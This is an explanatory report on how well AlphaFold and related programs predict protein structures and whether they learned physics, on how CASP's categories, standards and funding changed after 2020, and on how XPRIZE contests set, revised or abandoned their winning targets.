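Other critics accepted that the problem was to predict structures but disputed how well AlphaFold did it. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist, wrote within days that only two thirds of the predictions had matched experiment, and that DeepMind could not have known which ones until it saw the answers. He jokingly asked whether anyone would buy a satnav that was 67 per cent accurate. He deleted the joke on 12 December, conceding that the score measures how close a prediction comes to the experimental structure, and recommended AlQuraishi's post. A model that scores 85 misses the threshold of 90 for matching experiment but may still be very useful. AlphaFold's confidence estimates also give users some warning of where it may be wrong.

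Curry's other objection has held up better. DeepMind had reported an average error of about 1.6 Å, and he thought drug designers needed to know atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å. He couldn't tell whether DeepMind's figure covered every atom or only the alpha carbons. AlQuraishi's breakdown suggests that it covered only the alpha carbons, which is the more lenient measure. The median error was 1.6 Å for alpha carbons and 2.1 Å for all atoms, including side chains.

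Moore and his co-authors made a similar argument in their letter, estimating that even the best predictions were only about as accurate as experimental structures at 4 Å resolution. Resolution is the size of the finest detail the data show, and at 4 Å most side chains are hard to make out. The crystallographer John Helliwell disagreed in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*. He took AlphaFold's model of a human enzyme and adjusted it to fit X-ray data from the sheep version, which had a resolution of 2 Å. The adjusted model differed from the data by 21 per cent on the standard measure (the R factor), which is typical of a good structure at that resolution. He could also see where a sulphate ion sat, though AlphaFold had not predicted one.

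This is weaker evidence than it looks, because adjusting a model to fit the data moves its atoms. Helliwell showed that the prediction was a good starting point, but not that it was accurate before that adjustment. The sheep structure had also been public since the 1990s, so AlphaFold had probably trained on it. Helliwell treats predictions as hypotheses that need checking against data, so his view is closer to that of Moore's group than the title of his article suggests.

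Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. They took crystal structures from a six-month period starting in December 2021, after AlphaFold 2's release, and kept the 102 with the clearest density maps. A density map shows where the electrons in a crystal are, so a correct model should place its atoms where the map is dense. The team computed these maps without using the structures that the experimenters had deposited in the public database, but they did use AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

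On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56 against the maps and the deposited structures averaged 0.86. Part of the gap came from gentle distortions and domains pointing in slightly wrong directions. When the team bent each prediction towards the deposited structure to remove these errors, the average rose to 0.67, leaving most of the gap.

To allow for flexibility, the team also compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different kinds of crystal.

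| Measure | AlphaFold against experiment | Same protein in two kinds of crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone difference (RMSD) | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that the data rule out | 7% | 2% |
| Alpha carbons more than 2 Å apart | 10% (residues with the highest confidence) | 5% |

AlphaFold's errors were therefore larger than flexibility or crystal packing would explain. CASP's organisers had suggested, with good examples, that experimental error caused some of the mismatches in 2020. But in this larger sample, the deposited structures usually fitted the data much better than the predictions that differed from them. The sample was also easy, because AlphaFold had given 86 per cent of the residues its highest level of confidence. The figure for all human proteins is only 36 per cent, partly because many contain stretches with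 no fixed shape.

This dispute is about facts, and the critics were largely right. AlphaFold's predictions are often very close to experimental structures, but they are not accurate enough to replace experiments when the exact position of a side chain matters, as in drug design. A biologist who only wants to know whether two proteins are distantly related can ignore an error of 1 Å.

### Do the programs reproduce how proteins fold?

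AlphaFold and similar programs build a structure in stages, which might resemble the stages a real protein goes through. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested this in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, using 170 proteins whose folding other researchers had measured in the laboratory. Of these, 90 fold in a single step and 80 pause at a partly folded stage.

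The team modified seven prediction programs to output the structure at many points during each run, and DeepMind supplied equivalent runs from AlphaFold 2. The team ran most programs 200 times per protein. They recorded when each pair of helices or strands came into contact. They counted contacts that all formed in one burst as folding in a single step, and several bursts as pausing.

A coin toss would classify half the proteins correctly. RoseTTAFold, from Baker's group, was the best of the seven, at about 61 per cent. AlphaFold 2 scored about the same, though with only one run per protein. A simple formula based only on the length of the chain scored 66 per cent. Length was also better at predicting how fast the single-step proteins fold.

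The programs did even worse on the partly folded stages. For 11 proteins, experiments had shown which parts were already in place at that stage. Only EVfold, an older program, identified the contacts significantly better than chance, with an accuracy of 54 per cent. AlphaFold 2's runs covered nine of these proteins, and for seven of them the runs overlapped very little with the experimental results. Between 30 and 40 per cent of its intermediate structures also had atoms implausibly close together.

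The study is good evidence against using these programs to study folding paths, but weaker evidence for the claim in its title. A program could have learned much about which final shapes are stable and still reach them by an unnatural route, as the residue gas does. The researchers also note that laboratories sometimes disagree about how a given protein folds, and they found that the programs were slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds of folding apart.

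### Have they learned any physics?

Researchers have since tested more directly whether AlphaFold's predictions reflect physical principles, by changing a protein in ways that should change the prediction. Most of this work uses AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024 and can predict the structures of proteins together with other molecules.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, started with an enzyme that holds ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. They replaced every residue around its binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that had held the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the ATP there. Next they replaced the same residues with phenylalanine, which filled the pocket with 11 bulky rings. Two of the programs still left the ATP entirely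 inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. They also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the small molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were after the team disrupted their pockets.

Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so in some cases the molecule might really have stayed. The overlapping atoms are more clearly errors, because two atoms can't occupy the same space. The programs did respond to some changes, though. When the team attached more and more small chemical groups to a sugar so that it no longer suited its pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out, and Chai-1, another of the programs, moved it out immediately.

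Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced between 5 and 70 per cent of the residues in 200 protein sequences. They chose replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small oily one. With 40 per cent of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for the average single-chain protein. Its confidence score stayed above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction until more than 20 per cent had been replaced. The predictions of ESMFold, which does not use an alignment of related sequences, changed with far fewer replacements.

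The team suspects that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorised structures. Skolnick, who had also written with Chen, already doubted that such programs learn physics. The results fit his suspicion, but the team compared each new prediction with AlphaFold's original prediction, not with an experiment, so they don't know what most of the altered proteins would do. AlphaFold 3's predictions also changed just as little for proteins with no close relative in its training data as for those with one, which is not what one would expect from simple memorisation. Natural relatives often keep the same fold even when most of their residues differ, so training on natural proteins could well teach a program that many changes don't matter. AlphaFold 3 seems not to account for the fact that evolution has already filtered those natural changes.

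Feldman and colleagues' most telling result involves a smaller set of 15 proteins known to switch folds. They concentrated their changes on the regions that earlier experiments had linked to switching, but AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original fold.

AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. If two residues tend to mutate together across related proteins, they probably touch. An antibody and its target don't share this kind of evolutionary history, so a program that predicts how they fit together must be using something else, possibly physics. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* checked whether the good predictions resembled anything in the training data. AlphaFold 3 was significantly more accurate when its training set contained a similar complex, so at least part of its success comes from patterns learned in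 training.

Some evidence supports the other side. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026), researchers systematically disturbed AlphaFold 2's 93 million learned parameters to see what else it would produce. They found that the parameters hold information about a protein's possible shapes beyond the single structure the program normally returns. A simple lookup table with one answer per protein would not contain this information. But the public database often includes several related proteins recorded in different shapes, so the program could have learned this from examples too.

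Whether these programs have "learned physics" also depends partly on definition, since a program can do more than look up known structures without having a theory of folding. The tests show that their accuracy on natural proteins doesn't reliably carry over to sequences that evolution would not have produced. CASP's score can't reflect this weakness, because nearly all its targets are natural proteins.

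### What the Nobel Prize endorsed

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction". The citation contains neither "folding" nor "solved". The academy wrote in its press release that Hassabis and Jumper had developed an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem, which it identified as predicting proteins' structures. It therefore endorsed an answer to the third question and took no position on the other two.

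The prize also can't settle the argument about accuracy. A Nobel committee judges how important a discovery is. It doesn't set a threshold in advance, and it didn't need to decide whether a score of 90 was high enough or whether complexes should count. Harvard Medicine (2024) reported the award, then asked how much of the problem AI had solved.

Baker's half has more to do with the first question. Chemistry World describes his problem as creating proteins with shapes and functions never seen in nature. A designer has to find a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape, and a laboratory then makes the protein and checks whether it does. If it does, the designer has captured something about how sequence determines shape, even without a theory that explains why.

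## What has CASP tested since 2020, and what is still predicted badly?

After AlphaFold 2's success in 2020, CASP's organisers kept single protein chains in the contest but devoted more of it to other problems. Programs soon became much better at predicting complexes of several proteins. In the 2024 round, they still often failed to predict the structures of antibodies attached to their targets, RNA with no relative of known structure, and molecules that take more than one shape.

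### What the organisers dropped and added

In earlier rounds, entrants could predict only which residues touch each other, or try to improve a model that the organisers gave them. The organisers dropped both exercises for the 2022 round, CASP15. Deep-learning programs now predict contacts as part of their normal operation, and in 2020 nobody refined a model to the accuracy AlphaFold 2 reached directly. The organisers also stopped asking entrants to estimate the accuracy of other people's single-chain models.

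*New prediction categories in CASP15* (Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues, 2023) lists four additions: RNA structures, small molecules bound to proteins, accuracy estimates for complexes, and ensembles (the different shapes one molecule takes). Complexes had already been a category since 2014.

DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but the computational biologist Yang Zhang said in Nature's *After AlphaFold* that "everyone is using" its program, AlphaFold. The table gives the main results for 2022, from Kryshtafovych and colleagues, and for 2024, from *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). The figures for single chains and complexes use the best model from any group.

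| Category | CASP15 (2022) | CASP16 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Single protein chains | Backbone error (RMSD) under 3 Å for over 90% of targets, under 1 Å for 40% | Median GDT_TS above 90, almost unchanged since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | Interface score of 0.8 or more for over half of interfaces | Median interface score about 0.8 |
| RNA | 12 targets; older methods beat deep learning | 42 targets; deep learning still no better than older methods |
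| Small molecules on proteins | Older methods beat deep learning | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 Å |
| Several shapes of one molecule | Mixed results on a few targets | Partial success on 5 of 10 targets |

### Single chains

Scores for single chains have almost stopped rising, probably because most predictions agree with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* finds that the entrants got the overall fold of every target right. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room to improve predictions of the backbone.

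A biologist who runs the standard program may do worse than these scores suggest. In 2022, AlphaFold 2 with its default settings gave the best available quality for only about two thirds of targets. On the rest, groups gained ten or more points of GDT_TS by running the program many more times with varied settings and by choosing the related sequences more carefully. The gap had narrowed by 2024, when an automatic server called Yang-Server ranked first, with an average of 87.6 in CASP's *groups analysis*.

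The remaining failures are mostly in large proteins. In the 2024 results, 21 scoring units had a best score below 90, and 18 of those came from proteins of 500 residues or more. Proteins with few known relatives can also be hard to predict. The worst result of 2022 was for an aphid protein whose only known relatives belonged to one fast-evolving family, and their sequences were available only on a specialist website. Language models trained on protein sequences did poorly that year, though some researchers had hoped they would work without known relatives.

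### Complexes of several proteins

For a complex, the assessors want to know whether the chains touch in the right places. Their interface contact score combines two fractions: the share of predicted contacts that are real, and the share of real contacts that the model contains. It works out as

ICS = 2 × correct contacts / (predicted contacts + real contacts)

Suppose two chains make 100 contacts, and a model has 120, of which 88 are correct. The score is 2 × 88 / (100 + 120) = 0.8. A perfect model scores 1.

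Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, a joint assessment with CAPRI, a sister contest for complexes, reports high-quality models for about 40 per cent of targets, up from 8 per cent two years earlier. It credits the wide use of AlphaFold 2 and its version for complexes. The result was good evidence for AlQuraishi's 2020 prediction that complexes were now a matter of engineering. Progress then slowed. Scores rose a little in 2024, but the assessors thought some of the gain came from easier targets.

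Until 2024 the organisers had also told entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contains, which a biologist may not know. That year they withheld the number at first, and many groups still got it right for about 70 per cent of targets, usually from related complexes. Groups found it harder to pick the best of their own models. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the groups that produced the best models had a smaller lead when the assessors counted only the model each group had ranked first.

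### Antibodies

Antibodies bound to their targets are the most important kind of protein complex that is still predicted badly. An antibody and its target lack a shared evolutionary history, and *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* describes two ways developers have tried to get around this: generating a huge number of candidate models, and redesigning the network to depend less on related sequences, as DeepMind did in AlphaFold 3.

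In 2024 the most successful group, kozakovvajda, used an older technique, physics-based docking, to try out ways of fitting two proteins together, and then refined the results with several versions of AlphaFold. This worked well for a llama antibody fragment attached to human haemoglobin, but scores were still poor on three of the eight targets in the category. Eight targets are also too few to tell how reliable the approach is, because even if the other five all count as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent.

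### RNA

RNA is a chain of nucleotides that folds up partly by pairing them with one another. Programs predict the standard pairs, which form the double helices, well, but do much worse on the irregular pairs that help hold the rest of the molecule in place. For one target in 2024, the closest model contained none of the six irregular pairs that experimenters had seen, and one that they had not.

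A model of an RNA molecule can therefore have every standard base pair right and still be inaccurate. Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues compare two models of a small RNA switch from the 2022 round. One had every standard pair but was off by 9.9 Å. The other missed 7 per cent of them but was off by only 2.25 Å, because it had captured more of the irregular pairs.

Almost every RNA model in 2024 was poor when no related structure was available to copy, whatever the method. The organisers think the main reason is a shortage of training examples, since the public database released only 116 RNA-only structures that year. After the round, the RNA researcher Rhiju Das and colleagues used CASP's *Message Board* (2025) to announce a separate contest for RNA programs on the Kaggle platform. CASP (2026) wrote that deep learning was usually no better than classical methods in either contest, and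 that both kinds of method fail badly without a related structure, despite claims that deep learning had solved the problem.

### Small molecules

Most drugs are small molecules that sit in a pocket of a protein, so drug designers want to know exactly how a molecule sits there and how tightly it binds. The companies Roche and Idorsia gave CASP 228 unpublished complexes for the 2024 round. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it easily beat every entrant.

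AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, and computational researchers usually count anything within 2.5 Å as a success. The organisers doubt that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would accept that threshold. They suggest 1 Å, which slightly more than half of AlphaFold 3's predictions would fail. The targets were also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the database already contained fragments of many of the compounds. The organisers cite a benchmark in which accuracy fell sharply on new kinds of complex. This fits the experiments by Masters and colleagues, in which programs kept placing molecules in pockets that could no longer hold them.

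Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse. The assessors gave them a score of 0.42 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Ignoring ties, this means about 71 of every 100 pairs of compounds were in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing. Entrants did no better when the organisers gave them the experimental structures, so inaccurate structures can't be the main cause.

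More data may help with the structures. The OpenBind project aims to produce 500,000 protein–molecule complexes in five years. In August 2026, it released a set of 717 (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

### Molecules with several shapes

AlQuraishi had been less sure about alternative shapes, and later results support his caution. Only one of the five partial successes in 2024 included an accurate model of a previously unseen shape, though the database already held distant relatives in a similar state. In another test, entrants predicted the range of positions that a flexible six-residue link allows between two parts of a protein. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement.

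A correct answer is also hard to define. Experimenters had recorded two shapes of a piece of HIV's RNA, and the closest prediction fell between them. That prediction might be wrong, or it might show a real shape that the experiments missed.

One test in 2024 dealt with part of this problem. Entrants predicted where water and ions gather around an RNA molecule, and the assessors compared the predictions with two independent experiments. The agreement between the experiments gave an estimate of the highest score a prediction could reach. Predictions scored well below that estimate, though differences in experimental conditions may explain some of the gap.

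### The 2026 round

The CASP17 organisers gave antibodies and other immune complexes their own category, calling them a major failure area for deep learning. They also asked for proteins that are very large, sit in cell membranes or have few known relatives. Partway through the season, CASP had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets.

The organisers planned to publish the results around the opening of their conference in Rome at the end of November. In an early report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) wrote that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single chains and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their models. The information came from the Tianjin centre itself and consists of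 rankings without scores. A group can rank first on antibodies while getting most of them wrong, so we can't tell from the rankings whether the weakness of 2024 has gone.

### Did the organisers move the goalposts?

The organisers' older documents support the view that some CASP categories were separate questions from the start, but they don't support it for others. This bears on whether the organisers invented harder problems to keep their contest going, as someone who heard in 2020 that the problem was solved might suspect.

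The claim that CASP tested more than single protein chains "from the start" has the best support for complexes, which had their own category six years before AlphaFold 2's win. CASP's results page for 2018 ranks groups on them separately. Support is partial for small molecules, because from 2004 to 2012 entrants predicted where on a protein a molecule would bind, but not how it would sit there. RNA prediction had a similar blind test outside CASP, RNA-Puzzles, which the biologist Eric Westhof started in 2010. It joined forces with CASP in 2022, the year CASP also added ensembles. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes a contest that began with single chains and grew, so "from the start" is too strong.

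The organisers were also changing the categories long before AlphaFold. They added accuracy estimates in 2006 and refinement in 2008, and they did not expect to drop refinement so soon. Refinement is among the aims listed in NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024), the record of CASP's US government grant. The grant's description evidently predates the 2020 results, because it describes models as "still seldom competitive with experiment".

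The organisers have not moved the goalposts, because they have not raised the standard for single chains since AlphaFold 2 met it. They still write that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem, and their 2020 announcement had already excluded complexes. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* says that AlphaFold's success "freed CASP to shift its focus".

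The charge is more convincing for the standard used to judge complexes. In their report on 2022, the organisers assumed that an interface score above 0.8 approaches the limit of experimental accuracy. When the median score reached about 0.8 in 2024, they wrote that the limit was probably higher, though they had no data on it. They may well be right, but they could settle the question by scoring pairs of independent experimental structures against each other, as the assessors did for the water around RNA.

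CASP has also changed how it chooses targets. In its call for the 2026 round, it told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a structure is probably not a suitable challenge if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. This makes sense for a contest meant to drive progress, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A lower average in 2026 would not mean that programs had got worse, and it would be a poor guide to how they do on ordinary proteins. The rule also puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage, because a rival that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will look better on targets chosen for AlphaFold 3's failures.

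### Who pays for the test

CASP offers no prize money, but the centre that runs it at the University of California, Davis, needs staff and computers to collect targets, check submissions and calculate scores. The US National Institutes of Health had supported the centre since 2012 with a grant worth $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year. Money was already short that autumn, when the organisers said they did not expect to fund travel awards for successful entrants.

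The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. On 19 July the organisers announced that CASP was having funding difficulties and that Google DeepMind had made a "one-time unrestricted gift" to help until they found longer-term support. The 2026 round went ahead, with 269 registered groups.

Moult told Chen, in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, that researchers would have pursued some bad ideas for years if CASP had not clearly shown that they didn't work. CASP can only do this if people trust its results, and it is awkward for a contest to rely on a company whose programs it tests. Jumper also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, as does Baker.

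DeepMind would find it hard to influence the scores. Outside laboratories supply the structures, assessors may not enter the parts of the contest they judge, and anyone can download the predicted models and rescore them. A sponsor could more easily influence which problems the organisers choose. There is no sign of this so far, and the organisers collect structures that DeepMind's own program gets wrong, which a sponsor seeking flattering results would be unlikely to want.

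## What did teams have to do to win an XPRIZE, and what happened when none could?

The XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that the American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started in the 1990s, promises money to teams that reach a stated technical target by a deadline. CASP has no official pass mark, so every round produces a ranking however good or bad the models are, but an XPRIZE can end without any team reaching the target. In one such contest, the foundation extended the deadline several times and then let the prize lapse. In another, it paid out part of the purse. It also cancelled a contest two weeks before it was due to start.

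### How the foundation writes a target

The foundation starts with a broad aim, such as slowing climate change, and looks for a demonstration that a single team could complete within a few years. The conditions for winning are "always written down ahead of time", according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Meet the Judges of XPRIZE Carbon Removal*. Judges then decide whether a team's data are credible and its calculations sound.

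An XPRIZE target can change while the rules are in draft. The Carbon Removal prize, which Elon Musk's foundation funded with $100 million, at first required a prototype that could remove one ton of carbon dioxide a day, as Science & Enterprise reported. When the contest opened in April 2021, the requirement was 1,000 tonnes a year, nearly three times as much. The organisers planned to take comments until mid-May before turning their guidelines into rules, according to TRT World's *Elon Musk reveals rules for $100M XPRIZE Carbon Removal challenge*.

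Registered teams eventually sign a contract with the foundation, which has called it a Master Team Agreement. The foundation is freer to withdraw before they sign, and this determined what happened to a $10 million prize in 2013.

### Two flights in two weeks

In May 1996, Diamandis announced the first XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a privately funded spaceship that could carry three people on a suborbital flight (up to space and straight back down) twice within two weeks. He did not have the money, according to Scientific American's *How the Ansari X Prize Altered the Trajectory of Human Spaceflight*, and did not find a backer, the Ansari family, until 2002. The family paid for an insurance policy that would cover the prize if somebody won it by the end of 2004, so the deadline was based more on the insurance than on how long the engineering should take.

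The stated objective was a safe, reliable and reusable ship that would "demonstrate that private space travel is commercially viable", in the words of XPRIZE's *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry*. The organisers turned most of those adjectives into conditions that a judge could check:

- The ship had to reach 100 kilometres, a widely used boundary of space.
- It had to have room for three adults up to 188 centimetres tall and 90 kilograms in weight, according to HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize*.
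- It had to bring its crew back unhurt and without severe damage to itself.
- The same ship had to repeat the flight within two weeks, and the team could replace no more than 10 per cent of it, not counting fuel.

The organisers later let teams fly with a single pilot and carry ballast in place of the two passengers, as daviddarling.info's *Ansari X prize* explains. This spared two people the risk of an experimental flight without making the engineering easier, because the engine still had to lift the same weight.

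They applied the new version strictly. On 21 June 2004 SpaceShipOne, which the aircraft designer Burt Rutan had built with money from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, flew above 100 kilometres. According to IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Upate*, the flight did not count towards the prize because the ship was not carrying the weight of two passengers. Rutan's team added the weight, flew on 29 September and 4 October, and won.

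SpaceShipOne never carried a passenger, and it never flew again after winning the prize. Allen had spent more than $20 million to win $10 million, so the win was poor evidence that private space travel could be profitable. Virgin Galactic licensed the design for a larger tourist ship, but one broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing a pilot, and the company didn't fly paying customers until 2023. Its ships reached less than 90 kilometres, below the 100 kilometres the prize had required. Blue Origin flew a paying passenger above 100 kilometres in 2021, in a rocket of its own design.

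XPRIZE credits the Ansari contest with launching an industry worth $2 billion. That is hard to check, since Blue Origin and SpaceX both existed before anyone had won. The main business of private spaceflight has also turned out to be carrying satellites, cargo and crews to orbit, which is much harder than the flight to 100 kilometres that the prize required. Lifting a kilogram to that height takes about 1 megajoule, while the same kilogram at orbital speed (7.8 kilometres a second) has about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy. The prize proved that a small private company could build a reusable ship that reached space, but it offered much less evidence about whether anyone could make money from one.

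### A thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide

To win the Carbon Removal prize, teams had to run a working system that removed at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They also had to calculate what removal would cost at a million tonnes a year and show a path to a gigatonne, or a billion tonnes, conditions they could meet only on paper. A third party had to validate every demonstration, according to ANSA (2021).

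XPRIZE defined removal fairly strictly in a submission to the United Nations climate body. The carbon dioxide had to come from the air or the surface layer of the ocean and stay locked away for at least 100 years. Teams also had to subtract any emissions from the whole life cycle of their process. A team that took up 1,300 tonnes but emitted 350 tonnes by quarrying, grinding and driving lorries would have a net total of 950 tonnes and would fail.

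A team could count several sites together to reach 1,000 tonnes, as long as the sites were similar in design and performance, according to XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The judges reviewed each team's final submission alongside verification reports from the foundation.

More than 1,300 teams from 88 countries joined, and 20 reached the final. The foundation gave out $20 million along the way, of which $5 million went to student teams and $15 million to 15 milestone winners. In April 2025 it awarded the rest:

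| Team | Method | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Mati Carbon | Crushed rock on farmland | $50 million |
| NetZero | Charcoal made from crop waste | $15 million |
| Vaulted Deep | Organic waste injected underground | $8 million |
| UNDO Carbon | Crushed rock on farmland | $5 million |
| Two further teams | Special awards | $1 million each |

The grand prize winner and the runners-up each removed more than 1,000 net tonnes in the final year, according to XPRIZE (2025). The foundation's ultimate goal was ten million times that threshold. XPRIZE's *How Do You Design a $100M Prize?* cites a need for at least 10 gigatonnes of removal a year by 2050. A method that works at 1,000 tonnes could still run out of suitable land, rock or buyers long before it reached that scale. The judges could check the tonnage against data, but they could only assess a plan for reaching gigatonnes.

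XPRIZE also now states the cost condition more strictly, saying in its current summary that teams had to "prove affordability under $100 per tonne". The Kleinman Center's list of the three winning conditions doesn't include that figure. On cost, it requires only that teams calculate costs at a scale that most of them had not built, so they could model a cost of $100 per tonne at that scale but not prove it.

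### How much carbon does crushed rock take up?

Two of the four main winners spread crushed rock on fields, a method called enhanced rock weathering. Rain picks up carbon dioxide and becomes a weak acid, which slowly dissolves rocks such as basalt. Grinding the rock speeds this up by exposing more surface to the water. As the rock dissolves, it releases calcium and magnesium into the water, and the carbon stays dissolved there as bicarbonate. Rivers carry the bicarbonate to the sea, where it can remain for thousands of years.

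For calcium, the reaction in its simplest form is

CaSiO₃ + 2CO₂ + 3H₂O → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + H₄SiO₄

Each calcium ion balances two bicarbonate ions, so 40 grams of dissolved calcium can hold at most 88 grams of carbon dioxide. A team can therefore estimate how much carbon dioxide it has removed by measuring how much calcium has left the rock.

A fan-driven plant that captures carbon dioxide from the air can measure its output with a meter on the outlet pipe, but a team that spreads basalt on a field has to estimate the capture from changes in the soil. Suppose a farmer mixes 20 tonnes of basalt into the top 10 centimetres of a hectare. That layer weighs about 1,300 tonnes, so if the basalt is 7 per cent calcium, it raises the soil's calcium level by only about 0.1 percentage points. If a quarter of the basalt dissolves in a year, the team has to detect a drop of 0.027 points, while calcium levels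 can easily differ by 0.1 points from one spot in the field to the next. With 100 samples before and 100 after, the uncertainty in the average change would be about 0.014 points, or half the size of the drop.

Researchers partly solve this problem by comparing calcium with an element that barely dissolves, such as titanium, to work out how much basalt each sample started with. More samples also help. But scientists disagree about what to do next, because calcium can leave the rock without removing any carbon dioxide. Nitric acid from fertiliser can also dissolve basalt, without taking up any carbon. Calcium can stick to clay in the soil for years before it reaches a river, which delays the removal. Some of the bicarbonate may also turn back into carbon dioxide on its way to the sea.

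Some scientists therefore prefer to measure the water that drains from a field, since it contains the carbon that has left the soil. But this water is hard to collect, and a single year of measurements can miss removal that the soil has only delayed. The two approaches can give quite different figures for the same field and year.

This matters for a prize with a threshold. A team that estimates 1,100 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 30 per cent, may or may not have passed, while one at 3,000 tonnes would pass under almost any method. The foundation used third-party validators and leading scientists to check the teams' claims, but for the rock-weathering winners, the judges still had to rely partly on a model of the soil. The rule may have favoured this kind of method, because spreading rock on many farms within four years is cheaper than building a capture plant whose output is easy to meter.

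### The genome prize that the foundation cancelled

The Archon Genomics XPRIZE offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes, which means reading the order of the chemical bases in 100 people's DNA. Its organisers rewrote the targets once, moved the start date and then cancelled the contest. The 2006 figures in the table come from *Who Wants the X Prize* (Perkel), and the 2011 figures come from *Archon Genomics X Prize Revamps Rules Prior to 2013 Kick Off* (Davies, 2011) and *100 Centenarian Genomes in 30 Days Could Net $10 Million* (Alzforum).

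| Target | 2006 rules | 2011 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 100 genomes | 10 days | 30 days |
| Cost per genome | Under $10,000 | $1,000 or less |
| Errors | Under 1 in 100,000 bases | No more than 1 in 1,000,000 bases |
| Completeness | 98% | 98% |

The rules also required phasing, which means recording which variants sit together on the same copy of a chromosome. People inherit one copy of each chromosome from each parent. Two harmful variants in one gene can matter much more if they are on different copies, because then neither copy works.

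The original rules were well beyond what anyone could do. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Perkel that the Human Genome Project had completed about 93 per cent of the genome, with one error in every 10,000 bases. Only eight organisations registered over the next few years, and some observers blamed the 10-day limit and the phasing requirement. Meanwhile, commercial machines beat the $10,000 target. In October 2011 the organisers therefore extended the time limit to 30 days, cut the cost target to $1,000 and made the accuracy target ten times stricter.

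They also specified that if nobody met every target, teams that reached the top standard in accuracy, completeness or phasing would win smaller awards. The DNA would come from 100 volunteers aged over 100, so that the results would also help researchers who study healthy ageing.

The organisers expected 10 to 15 teams. They moved the start from January to September 2013. Registration had been open for most of a year when Davies (2012) reported the first official entrant in *Ion Torrent Named First Entrant in Genomics X Prize Competition*. Church's group became the second. In August 2013, two weeks before the teams were due to start, the foundation cancelled the contest, according to Harvard Medical School's *Organizers Cancel Archon Genomics X Prize*.

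Diamandis explained the decision in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation*. He wrote that sequencing was getting cheaper and faster without the contest, so the prize was no longer encouraging the changes its sponsors had wanted. Companies could sequence a genome for less than $5,000 in a few days or less, and were "moving quickly towards the goals". The foundation could return the $10 million to the sponsors because nobody had yet signed a Master Team Agreement.

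Phillippa Brice of the PHG Foundation, a British health policy group, called this bad news for the entrants, according to an NBC report quoted in NASA Watch's *Google Lunar X Prize* (2013). They had prepared for a test that no longer existed and had no claim on the money.

### Had the market met the targets?

By the foundation's own figures, the market had not met the cost target, since a genome cost just under $5,000 and the rules allowed only $1,000. The price was not obviously falling fast, either. When the revised rules came out, the geneticist Craig Venter, who co-chaired the prize, had told Scientific American, in *Craig Venter Sets X PRIZE for Human Genome Sequencing*, that a genome cost about $4,000. Diamandis was right about the direction of prices, since the sequencing company Illumina announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014, five months after the cancellation.

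Accuracy is the larger problem, and Diamandis gave no figure in his notice for how accurate companies' sequencing had become. A copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases, so a limit of one error per million bases allows about 3,000 errors. A typical person differs from the standard reference sequence at more than 4 million places. A machine that got 99 per cent of those differences right would still make at least 40,000 mistakes, well over the limit even if it were doubled to cover both copies of the genome. Venter had complained that two companies' machines would give different answers for the same person, and doubted that any machine then available could win.

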